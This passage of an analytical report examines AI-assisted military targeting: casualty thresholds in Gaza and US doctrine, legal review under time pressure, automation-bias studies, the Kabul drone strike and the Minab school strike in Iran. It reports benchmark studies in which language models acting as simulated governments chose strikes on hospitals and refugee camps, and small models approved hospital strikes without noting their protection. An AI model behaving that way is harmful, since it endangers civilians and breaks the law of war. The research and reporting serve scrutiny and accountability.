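Later reporting has mostly supported the high figures for commanders. *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, an investigation into strikes on tunnels republished by the French academic association AURDIP, draws on accounts from 15 officers in military intelligence and the Shin Bet security service. They said the army had authorised "triple-digit numbers" of civilian deaths when it targeted senior commanders, and had told US officials the expected figures in real time.

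Common Dreams' *Classified IDF Intel Reveals 83% of Palestinians Killed in Gaza Are Civilians* (2025) summarises an August 2025 report by the Guardian and +972 on a classified Israeli intelligence database. By May the database identified 8,900 fighters by name, which implied that five in six of the dead were civilians. This calculation counts everyone not in the database as a civilian, so the true share of civilians may be lower. In December 2023 an Israeli official had told The Washington Post that two civilians had been killed for each militant. That ratio covers the first two months of the war, while the database figure covers the first 19. Neither figure separates air strikes from ground fighting, so they can't show how accurate the estimates for individual houses were.

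In September 2026 Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage. It draws on interviews with 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. Abraham and Szor (2026) argue that the army calculated civilian deaths in advance and that the killing was intentional. One interviewee describes an on-screen neighbourhood map where staff could select a building and see how many people a strike might harm. The same person speaks of an approval for 500 deaths.

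The military called that claim "completely false", according to Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026). It said it had never planned or approved a strike expected to kill anywhere near 500 civilians, that nobody could verify the interviewee's role, and that people, not AI systems, select targets. No other published account supports the figure of 500 for one strike. The figure may come from confusion with the order of 8 October 2023, reported by Kingsley, that let strikes endanger up to 500 civilians in total per day, but this is only a guess.

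In Eichner (2026), *Israeli Air Force pilot rejects NAZA claim*, a reserve air force colonel who had not seen the film defended the process. The colonel said that staff reject a target if there is any doubt about it, and that a crew can still delay the strike, change the bomb or warn the residents. Grobman (2026), in *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, argues that estimates were inputs into decisions, not the decisions themselves. The film's critics and its makers therefore agree that staff estimated the harm before strikes, but disagree about whether an officer then weighed the number or only compared it with a limit.

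That October, the Israeli newspaper Haaretz published soldiers' accounts of the same rules. According to an Arabic summary by the Palestinian Information Center (2026), a partisan outlet, officers could carry out strikes expected to harm 20 civilians without senior approval, and the army bombed some buildings without evacuating them so that the target could not escape. The October 2023 order gives the same figure of 20. By August 2026 the rules were far tighter, and every targeted killing needed approval from the highest level, according to Israel National News' *Dramatic change in Gaza strike policy* (2026).

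### How a judgment becomes a rule

Each shortcut has a defence. A scoring model finds people whom analysts had never tracked, a fixed threshold saves officers from arguing each case from scratch, and the phone formula takes seconds, whereas tracing phones takes an hour. Together, the shortcuts leave officers very little to decide. The model supplies a name, the tracking software an address and the formula a number. If the number is below the threshold, the strike may proceed. An officer could still object, but no step requires anyone to judge whether killing this person justifies the expected civilian deaths.

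This also removes an unwritten limit on total deaths. When analysts spent days on each target, the time this took limited the number of strikes, and so the number of deaths a threshold could permit. Lavender marked up to 37,000 people. A threshold of 20 civilians for each of them would have permitted 740,000 deaths, about a third of Gaza's population. Nobody planned that, and the army struck far fewer people than it listed. But a limit per strike does not limit the total, and the cap of 500 a day, which did, lasted two days. Michael Schmitt, a law scholar at West Point, told Kingsley that officers might have read the cap as a quota.

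The threshold also stays the same when the target's identification is doubtful. Abraham's sources said that on days when they ran short of targets, they lowered the Lavender score needed to mark someone as a target. They also said that the limit on civilian deaths applied to all suspected junior militants, regardless of rank, importance or age. An officer could therefore accept as many civilian deaths in a strike on someone who barely met the cutoff as in a strike on a confirmed fighter. An officer judging each strike individually should accept fewer civilian deaths when the identification is weaker, because the expected military gain is lower.

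Some officers preferred the rule. One told Abraham that a statistical mechanism was more trustworthy than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, since angry people judging case by case can do worse than a consistent rule, but it holds only if the rule's inputs are sound, and the army's own analysts were saying the headcounts were not. Another source, who defended relying on Lavender's lists, said checking a junior militant was not worth an officer's time. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, concludes that the evidence points to AI tools serving speed more than accuracy.

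### Thresholds in the US military

The US military adopted casualty limits partly to keep its own lawyers from blocking strikes. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, an armed Predator drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. A lawyer at Central Command objected that the four people nearby might be civilians, and Omar drove off. Peter Gersten, a retired air force officer who ran the Predator cell, told Defense Daily that a conference some months later set limits in advance so that commanders could answer such objections. Under a limit of six, the general could fire with four people present.

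The limit on expected civilian deaths was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By 2011 it was called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. It varied with the target, and Gersten gave 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. Because officers could exceed the limit if someone higher up agreed, a limit of zero was weaker than the rule President Obama announced in 2013, which allowed drone strikes on terrorists only with near-certainty that no civilian would be hurt. In 2014 the White House said it was not applying that rule to the bombing of Iraq and Syria, according to *Obama administration eases policy on preventing civilian casualties in Iraq, Syria* (Dilanian, 2014).

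For a long time, the usual limit on accepted civilian deaths in strikes against Islamic State was zero. Defense Daily dates the relaxation to the end of 2016, but Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) already described higher limits in April of that year.

The Pentagon dropped the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018, with version C of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction. A spokesman told Defense Daily that the Pentagon had not found the numbers "to be either effective or useful". The public 2015 text of the instruction still describes the old threshold, and outsiders cannot tell whether a version after C has restored one.

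People who wanted to keep the threshold argued that it made commanders discuss which losses are acceptable. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that without a number, or something like it, nothing makes them have that discussion. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, saw strong evidence that civilians fare better when the number is low, especially because air crews are so far from the people below. That evidence is suggestive at best, since commanders tend to set low numbers in campaigns where they are already being careful.

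The critics disagreed with one another. David Deptula, a retired general, thought that a threshold of zero goes well beyond what the law requires and prolongs wars, giving groups like Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Gersten objected that a number cannot reflect the confusion and speed of combat. Garlasco's objection is the most damaging to thresholds in general. The Pentagon did not compare expected deaths with actual ones, so a threshold sets a precise limit on a quantity that nobody has shown the military can predict.

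As deputy commander in the war against Islamic State, Gersten sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, to ask for a limit of around 15 civilian deaths. Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". This suggests that higher approval was close to a formality, although officers may choose not to wake a four-star general over a weak case, and those cases leave no record. In Gaza, officers needed no permission for a limit of 20. A given limit can therefore restrain strikes or license them, depending on how hard it is to exceed and whether anyone still weighs the strikes below it.

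### Can a threshold satisfy proportionality?

Proportionality requires weighing the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, but a threshold covers only the harm. The argument against using a threshold is that no number of deaths can be judged excessive or not without knowing what the attack would gain. A single threshold treats killing 15 civilians to stop a rocket crew about to fire on a city the same as killing 15 to reach a lookout asleep at home. One of Abraham's sources, an officer in a target operations room, concluded that proportionality "did not exist" in practice. The National's *How Israel moved its own goalposts on civilian deaths in Gaza bombings* (2024) contrasts the treaty's wording with strikes on low-level Hamas members in their homes.

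The best defence of preset limits on civilian deaths is that lawyers and generals can decide in advance what a brigade commander or an ordinary fighter is worth militarily and set a limit for each rank. Officers choosing strikes at night have no time to work this out from scratch. The law gives no ratio, so two careful commanders may reach different answers about the same house, and a shared limit makes them more consistent. An officer can still refuse a strike that falls below the limit. If each target is assessed individually, as the Israeli military says, the limit only determines who makes the decision.

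A preset limit on civilian deaths is compatible with the law, and probably useful, if each strike below it still has to be justified. It fails if it is treated as permission, because it applies an average for a category of targets to a particular attack, and the military advantage of killing an average junior fighter is small. Comparisons with other armies are relevant to how high a limit is reasonable. *Assessing Israel's Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza* (Lattimer, 2023) argues from a strike on Jabalia that Israel tolerated several times as many civilian deaths as the United States had against Islamic State. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, told the NZ Herald that in 2014 the accepted ratio was one civilian for a high-level militant. Israel replies that Hamas's tunnels and its use of civilian buildings make this war different,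 which could justify a higher number for a particular target but hardly the same higher number for every junior fighter.

The forecast also matters legally, because proportionality depends on what a commander could reasonably expect. A commander who honestly believes that two people are in a house has expected two deaths, but that belief is harder to defend after American officers and air force analysts have warned that the model behind it is unreliable. The duty to take feasible precautions then requires a better count where one is possible. In Gaza, some units traced phones and listened in before a strike, but seven officials and soldiers told the Times that officers often had too little time or too few resources for this because there were so many targets.

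## Legal review and the decision to strike

A military lawyer reviewing a proposed strike receives a file, filled in by other people or their software, that includes the number of civilians expected to be present. The lawyer has to advise the commander on distinction and proportionality, but usually cannot observe the facts on which both judgments depend.

### What a lawyer can check

The Joint Staff placed the legal review after the intelligence review in 2009, so the lawyer works from other people's findings. Under the US procedures, the contents of a file divide roughly like this:

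| In the file | What the lawyer can check | What the lawyer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Category, such as "ammunition depot" | Whether such an object is a military objective, and whether the rules of engagement allow an attack on it | That the building is still a depot |
| Satellite images | Their dates, and whether someone approved the use of old ones | That an analyst looked for signs of a new use |
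| No-strike comparison | That staff used the latest list | That the list includes every protected place nearby |
| Estimate of civilian harm | Whether it exceeds the threshold, and whether the order includes restrictions such as "Night attack only" | The type of each building and the number of people in it |
| Expected military advantage | Whether the reason is specific enough to weigh against the harm | The analysis of the enemy behind it |

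In the case of the depot that has become a clinic, the lawyer finds a lawful target category, a recent image, no conflict with the no-strike list and a low estimate of civilian harm, and so advises going ahead. A second lawyer with the same file would probably give the same advice.

The lawyer can still ask when someone last confirmed what the building is for, and how they knew. This takes no intelligence training, and a vague answer is a good reason to hold back the strike. But the lawyer has to think to ask even when the file shows no problem, and an analyst needs time to find the answer. Mistakes in the civilian harm estimate are harder for a lawyer to spot. The Joint Staff's 2009 course for making these estimates took 40 hours. A lawyer who has not taken it can compare the estimate with the threshold, but probably won't notice that an analyst used the population density for the wrong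 kind of building.

### Minutes per target

AI nomination can give lawyers many more files to review in the same number of hours. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which, with Maven, needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

If those 20 people each worked 12 hours a day and did nothing except review targets, they would have 14,400 minutes a day between them. The United States credits its AI systems with generating about 1,000 targets a day in Iran, according to Shoker and Dorsey's *Testing the Limits* (2026). At that rate, each target would get 14.4 minutes for vetting, the no-strike comparison, the civilian harm estimate and the legal review combined. If two of the 20 were lawyers, each target would get 86 seconds of a lawyer's time.

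US forces struck an average of 342 targets a day over the first 38 days in Iran. Manson puts Maven's capacity at 5,000 targets a day, and Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, report that the Pentagon aims to generate up to 1,000 an hour.

| Targets per day | Time per target, all 20 reviewers | Time per target, two lawyers |
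|---|---|---|
| 342 | 42 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 1,000 | 14 minutes | 86 seconds |
| 5,000 | 3 minutes | 17 seconds |
| 24,000 (1,000 an hour) | 36 seconds | 4 seconds |

This staff is hypothetical, and the number of lawyers who reviewed targets in Iran is not public. Staff may have reviewed many of the first day's targets months or years earlier, which would have given them more time per file but made the files more likely to be out of date. A command can also add lawyers. In one 12-hour day, 42 lawyers could review 1,000 targets at half an hour each, and a military with thousands of lawyers could assign that many.

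Shoker and Dorsey report that during the war US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a second "ruthless review" of the JAG Corps, the military's lawyers. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which works on reducing civilian harm, shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025.

The centre helped build tools that could save reviewers time, including an AI assistant and a layer of civilian information for Maven. The Pentagon says that in an Army exercise they cut the time needed to validate such information by 97 per cent. Shoker and Dorsey object that a faster check may not be more accurate. The benefit also depends on whether the command uses the time saved to review doubtful targets or to approve more strikes.

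Some reviews in Gaza were shorter still. Abraham's sources said an intelligence officer spent 20 seconds on a name, but this does not show how long lawyers took. The officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why Lavender had marked someone. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At half an hour per name, 20 officers working 12 hours a day would have needed 77 days. According to The Conversation, an Israeli intelligence officer told Middle East Eye that having a person review every target was "not feasible at all". The head of Israel's signals-intelligence unit had described people as a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets.

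In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues cite a later Washington Post investigation and say the early reports of reviews lasting seconds are probably incorrect. They say the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. Both accounts could be partly right, since commanders may have chosen the cut-off score, leaving officers to check little beyond whether the person was a man.

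### Files that look complete

A lawyer with four minutes to review a target file will mostly look for something unusual. When analysts compiled the files, one who knew little about a building might have left gaps, and the lawyer could ask about them. Software can fill in every field for every target, from old records as easily as from new ones, so a complete file is weaker evidence that somebody has studied the target.

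Woodcock and Dorsey add that when one interface uses several models, users have trouble finding out where the data came from or how good it is. A language model's summary can also leave out dates. For example, a lawyer who reads "an ammunition depot that supplies coastal missile units" cannot tell that "depot" comes from a ten-year-old entry and the missile units from a call intercepted last week. Including a date and a source link for each detail would largely solve this, provided the lawyer has time to open the links.

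Livingstone reports, without giving a source, that Claude drafts a legal justification for each strike. If so, the lawyer starts with a finished argument for attacking and has to argue against it to reach a different conclusion. A draft that also gave the best reasons to refuse the strike would help, as long as the model had access to information supporting those reasons.

### Do people defer to the machine?

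*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a 2022 survey that tested how readily people accept a machine's advice about military targets. The participants were 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds in which they had either ten or seven seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft.

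After answering, most participants received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and randomised whether the recommendation was right. Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the probability of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle of the scale, and 16 per cent for those with the most. This suggests that a little knowledge of AI makes people rely on it more, and that further knowledge makes them more careful. However, these percentages measure reliance on the adviser, which is not a bias when the advice is correct.

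In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were about the same age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for other differences between the groups, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent.

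Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that people ignore good advice far more often than they follow bad advice. That rate is probably too high. They describe these as trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, but their total of 516 cadet trials is close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). If the total does include all those rounds, cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer were counted as rejecting the advice.

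The cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference. Careful officers may therefore trust a model more if an agency has accredited it, so it is important that the accreditation reflects the conditions they work in.

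These experiments probably understate automation bias in a targeting cell. The participants gave their own answer before they received any advice, while an officer reviewing a nomination sees the machine's answer first. In the easy rounds, the correct answer was also visible in the picture, whereas nothing in the file on the former depot would show the clinic. The cadet experiment also did not cover errors of omission, in which people fail to act because a machine gave no warning, as when an officer takes "no conflict found" as proof that there is no school.

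A more reliable system could make the remaining mistakes harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 research review that found more automation bias with consistently very accurate tools than with tools whose accuracy varied. They also give an example of people wrongly rejecting a system's output. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

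### Language models tested on the law of war

Language models could take over part of the legal check, or at least offer a second opinion. Published tests suggest they would do this well or badly depending on the task. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which Mavi, Găitan and Coronado sent eight models 322 openly unlawful requests, such as questions about how to attack civilians. Most models refused more than 90 per cent of the requests, and OpenAI's GPT-4o refused over 98 per cent.

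*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) contains 519 multiple-choice questions based on US texts on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. One is about what limits an attack that would probably harm 15 civilians. The models tested, most of them small or already old by then, averaged between 81 and 95 per cent, with GPT-4o tied for the top score. Each question has three possible answers, and in the published examples the wrong ones are fairly easy to rule out.

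*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three language models acting as governments in 90 simulated crises, 30 for each model. In each of 14 turns, a model chose three actions from a list of 30 that included attacks on targets labelled as a hospital or a refugee camp. GPT-4o attacked at least one civilian target in about a third of its crises, Google's Gemini 2.5 in a sixth and Meta's Llama 3.1 in two-thirds. Average expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall concedes that half the available actions were strikes, which may have made the models more aggressive.

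GPT-4o refused nearly all the openly unlawful requests and answered 95 per cent of the legal questions correctly, but still chose to attack civilian targets in about a third of its simulated crises. Models seem to answer questions about a legal rule more easily than they follow it while pursuing another goal. A test of legal knowledge alone would be a poor basis for letting a model recommend targets.

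Of these tests, *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers the most recent models, evaluated in January and February 2026. The researchers wrote 136 scenarios from wars since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models for a course of action. Other language models graded the answers against checklists written by experts in military law. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92 per cent of cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85 per cent. Three small models that can run on a laptop complied in 31 to 38.5 per cent, and one of them fell to 7.5 per cent when the researchers compressed it to run faster. Newer large models may well score higher, but an army that wants software to work without a connection to a data centre may have to rely on the small ones.

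Li and colleagues found that when models broke the law, it was usually because they had failed to identify a legal limit that applied. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. A model can identify a hospital only if its information includes one, and when the researchers removed facts from the scenarios or added contradictory reports, the models' decisions became much worse. A model used in legal review would therefore miss a hospital that is absent from the depot's file, as the lawyer would, unless it also searched other sources.

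None of these tests measures how well a lawyer and a model work together under time pressure. Shoker and Dorsey argue that militaries need to test this, including the data, the interface, the staff and the pace of operations, before they use such a system.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

People can also settle on a wrong answer without AI. On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. The US military expected another attack and had intelligence that it might involve a white Toyota Corolla. Three days later, drone operators followed a white Corolla driven by Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. They watched him for eight hours, according to The Intercept (2021), and then fired a missile at the car in his family's courtyard. The strike killed Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

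The team had mistaken ordinary errands for preparations. Ahmadi and his colleagues had loaded containers of water into the car, and the people watching thought the containers were explosives. Someone unaware of the warning would probably have seen men loading a car, but once the team believed Ahmadi was the bomber, each stop seemed to confirm it.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the Air Force, interviewed 29 people about the Kabul drone strike, 22 of them directly involved. He blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" (Axios, *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike*, 2021). The video showed a child in the compound two minutes before launch, but nobody noticed in time (CBS News, *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*). Said noted that he had weeks to study the same data that the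 strike team had to judge within hours (Coffee or Die, *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*).

More time per target would not be enough by itself. The Kabul team had eight hours for one car, more than 30 times the 14 minutes per target in the example above, but spent them gathering support for a mistaken belief. Said recommended giving someone the job of questioning a strike team's conclusions. Such a person is more useful when AI nominates targets, because a nomination can give the team a belief about a target before anyone has examined it.

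Said warned against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from this one, calling it "very unique". Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* found this too narrow and argued that the case raised serious questions about the methods behind the whole drone programme. The criticism seems fair, since confirmation bias is not peculiar to Kabul. Said found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence by any individual, and called the failure "an aggregate process breakdown", according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). In December 2021 the Pentagon announced that it would not punish anyone.

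### Does human approval preserve responsibility?

Militaries that use AI to propose targets often defend the practice by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, gives a legal version of this argument. It argues that the law judges commanders by what a reasonable commander would have done, whatever tools they use. It declines to recommend that Australia adopt "meaningful human control" as a separate standard, but proposes procedures meant to serve the same purpose.

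This position has a strong point, because legal duties belong to people and do not pass to the software. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that blind reliance on a system mostly reflects human error, unless the military's own procedures call for accepting the system's recommendations. Their results with the cadets somewhat support the hope that training reduces such errors.

The opposing view is that approval is not really judgment if the person approving cannot check the result. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that AI systems increasingly leave people to ratify results, and that people check facts and raise doubts during the delays that militaries want to remove. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, conclude that human oversight formally exists but that incentives, automation bias and opaque systems undermine it. The International Committee of the Red Cross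 has also long argued that people must make the legal judgments and need enough time and information to do so.

Woodcock and Dorsey also worry that the legal standard could weaken. If approving 1,000 targets a day becomes normal, courts and investigators may start to judge commanders by what a reasonable commander could have checked at that speed, and a high pace would then excuse the mistakes it causes. The defenders' best reply is that a commander can choose a slower pace, so a check may have been feasible even if the chosen pace left no time for it. Shoker and Dorsey add that better technology can raise the standard, because it makes more precautions possible.

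Responsibility may also fall on people other than the officer who approves a strike. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), legal researcher Marta Bo explains that planners can choose which data a targeting platform uses and have it flag old data. Failing to do this properly can breach the duty to take precautions. Such a breach is not automatically a war crime, but Bo argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent or recklessness. Bo also warns that opaque AI systems could make it harder to establish who was at fault.

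The law still holds people responsible, as defenders of human approval argue. But this protects civilians only if the threat of being held responsible changes what officers do, or if the person approving a strike can find out that the target is wrong. Kabul is discouraging on the first condition, since people made every decision and nobody was punished. A lawyer with 86 seconds can stop a strike that is unlawful on the facts in the file, such as an attack on a building listed as a working hospital, but has little chance of discovering that a building listed as a depot has become a clinic.

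## The strike on the Minab school, step by step

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran near the Strait of Hormuz. The building had once belonged to a naval base, and the US target database still listed it as a military site. According to O'Connor, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by 26 November, so most of what outsiders know about the American side comes from officials who spoke anonymously. They agree that the record was wrong and that no check stopped the strike, but they are much less clear about which checks anyone carried out.

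### From naval base to school

A 2013 satellite image shows the school building inside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that answers to Iran's supreme leader. By 2016 a fence separated the school from the base, and the school had its own entrance. These dates come from a CNN report summarised in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The New York Times also dated the separation to between 2013 and 2016, in a story that the Oman Observer ran as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). The Times journalists noticed that the watchtowers near the building were gone, that there were three public entrances, and that a sports field had been painted on the asphalt and the walls had been painted blue and pink.

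The Washington Post's analysis, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, dates the wall to 2015 and the new entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. Bloomberg gives the latest dates for these changes. Its September investigation, summarised in Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, found that the walls and entrances were apparently complete by 2017 and that an image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. Even by Bloomberg's dates, the building had looked like a school for about eight years when the missiles hit.

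The school was one of more than 30 with the same name, set up for families close to the Guard or other state institutions, according to *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press investigation published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Some pupils had a father at the base next door, and others were local children. Legally this makes no difference, because the children of officers are civilians.

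Routine upkeep of the target database should have caught the change. A person familiar with the process told the Post that this was probably the job of either Central Command's intelligence staff or the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The DIA had historically paid more attention to China, North Korea and Iran's missiles than to Iran's navy. In March, investigators did not yet know whether the agency had newer information about the site. Central Command still received a military code for the site, so any upkeep that took place had not corrected it.

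The accounts differ on how the building was labelled in the record. One person told the Post that it had been identified as a factory and approved as a target. Another knew of an arms depot in the same area and was not sure whether the school had been mistaken for it. The Los Angeles Times reported that it was classified as a naval facility. An Iranian news agency described the complex as including a workshop for furniture and household appliances, which might explain the factory label, though no report makes that connection. By September the evidence strongly favoured a wrong label over a missile meant for the building next door.

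### The note of 2019

According to The Decoder's summary of the Los Angeles Times's account, an intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. A US official told the AP that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike. If so, someone in the US intelligence system knew the building was a school, not only that the site had changed.

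The analyst noticed the school and recorded it, but no report shows that anybody then asked for a new code or proposed adding the building to the no-strike list, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff expect such requests. The AP's source said the discovery did not spread far enough among the staffs and agencies, and that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school.

A simple search of both systems by coordinates would have found the note, if the analyst had recorded the position. An ordinary web search might have been enough to identify the school, which had kept a website for years, as The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* shows. But the target database had no place for such public information.

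### Repeated reviews and a seven-year-old picture

According to the Los Angeles Times, staff reviewed the building several times after 2019, but nobody updated the database. The reports do not describe these reviews. If reviewers only confirmed that the building was still standing at the recorded coordinates, they would have found no error. A former senior defence official, quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, said that once a building is in the database, it may not be reviewed again until a strike is considered.

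The New York Times found that the imagery was seven years old, according to The Decoder. Its age explains less of the error than is usually assumed. If both newspapers have their dates right, a picture from early 2019 would already have shown a school, with its fence, entrances and football pitch. More likely, nobody compared the picture with an even older one, or people used it to locate the building without asking what the building was for.

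Accounts differ on how easy the change was to see. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, described subtle changes and thought that a reviewer with outdated information had little reason to doubt the label. The painted walls and sports field that the Times describes do not sound subtle. Both accounts may be true, because a reviewer checking a naval compound may see only a yard with lines on it where someone who already knows the building is a school sees a playground.

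Collateral damage estimation has its own safeguard against old pictures, the 90-day limit on their age. A picture from early 2019 would have been about 28 times as old as the limit allows. No public account reports whether an analyst made an estimate for this strike or which images the analyst used. The age limit may have been ignored, or the estimate may have used newer pictures of the surroundings that nobody used to question the target.

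The neighbouring targets gave analysts further chances to identify the school. Satellite images show at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres, so planners had several aimpoints near the school. The estimate for any of them should have included a search of the surrounding area for civilian buildings. But if analysts trusted the military code, they would have left the school out, as they would a barracks. The formula also assigns no occupants to a building listed as military and not as dual-use, so the calculation would not have produced a restriction such as "Night attack only". The missiles hit on a Saturday morning, which is a school day in Iran.

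### Was the school on the no-strike list?

No published report states whether the school was on the no-strike list. It probably was not, because a search for school codes would not return a building with a military code. The AP found that target developers did not know of the school, which also suggests it was not listed. Military experts told Albergotti that a target identified as a school would have come off the target list.

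The school may have had a second, correct record that nobody matched with the first. In that case, the required comparison between the no-strike list and the target list should have produced an alarm, and no source mentions one. Until the Pentagon publishes the relevant part of the no-strike list as it stood on 27 February, the school's absence from it remains an inference.

The medical clinic beside the school suggests that the gap affected more than one record. According to the Post, additional walls separated the clinic from the surrounding buildings in 2022, so it too had been visibly distinct for several years. Airwars (2026) records that missiles hit the school and the adjacent pharmacy, and names a pharmacy technician among the dead. No report gives the clinic's code.

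Wes Bryant, a former special operations targeting specialist, joined the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2024 and led its work on assessing civilian harm. He told the AP that people in the building knew the no-strike list was out of date, and that the center's work on updating it stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff. Even without the cuts, the center might not have reached Minab before the strike.

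### Vetting, and the warnings

Vetting is designed to catch this error, but it is optional. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but according to the Los Angeles Times it is unclear whether the command asked for formal vetting. Three people who know the process told the Post that older targets may not have been vetted again, given the speed and scale of the operation. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

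CNN's story on KEYT says that the DIA was asked to take part in an initial, "more surface-level" review, and that a more thorough analysis would probably have helped. This suggests that the agencies looked over the list quickly and that the deeper check did not happen, at least for this target, though CNN does not say so directly.

The warnings in the Pentagon's target-development platform seem to have worked as a safeguard. On 7 July CNN reported, citing three sources, that the platform contained repeated warnings that the intelligence behind targets in Iran was years old and needed vetting again. According to the report, senior commanders bypassed the warnings, and the targets went on the strike list. Two of the sources said the reason was "expediency", as commanders did not want to delay the start of the war. Central Command did not respond when The New Arab asked about the report.

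If this is accurate, officers used records of a kind they knew to be unreliable, rather than trusting a record they had no reason to doubt. But the warnings, as CNN describes them, were about the age of the records, and none is reported to have said that this building was a school. If a large part of the list carried the same warning, a commander could learn very little from it about which targets to worry about.

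A proper check might have delayed the strikes by two or three days. If an analyst needed 15 minutes, a figure invented for illustration, to compare a record with a current image and a map, a thousand targets would take 250 hours, or one 12-hour day for 21 analysts. Doubtful sites would take longer. The DIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the regional commands, according to the Times. Commanders could also have struck the recently checked targets first and held back the others.

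### The reviewers who were missing

Bloomberg reported that Central Command's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, part of a Pentagon-wide cut of roughly 90 per cent that left fewer than 20 civilian harm staff. No civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site. This review is the only check that reporters have plainly said did not happen.

A former Pentagon official told the AP that the bombing was a natural result of these cuts, which overstates their role. The record had already been wrong for years when the Pentagon created the civilian harm programme in late 2022, and it stayed wrong while the programme was fully staffed. Ten people covering 1,000 targets would also have had 100 each. Still, unlike a targeting team, a civilian harm team starts from sources such as lists of schools and maps made by aid groups, and in this case those sources were correct.

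The legal review probably took place, since military lawyers check Central Command's target list, but nobody has described it. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March, points out that a review based on the DIA's old classification would not have revealed the mistake. Three-star officers usually approve such targets, but it is not publicly known who approved this one.

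Albergotti's sources say that people would also have reviewed the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If reviewers noticed something odd, they usually asked for computer vision software that compares images taken at different times. This software was the best suited to finding a new wall, but its use depended on a person first suspecting something. Nobody has established whether the reviewers asked for it.

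### The morning of 28 February

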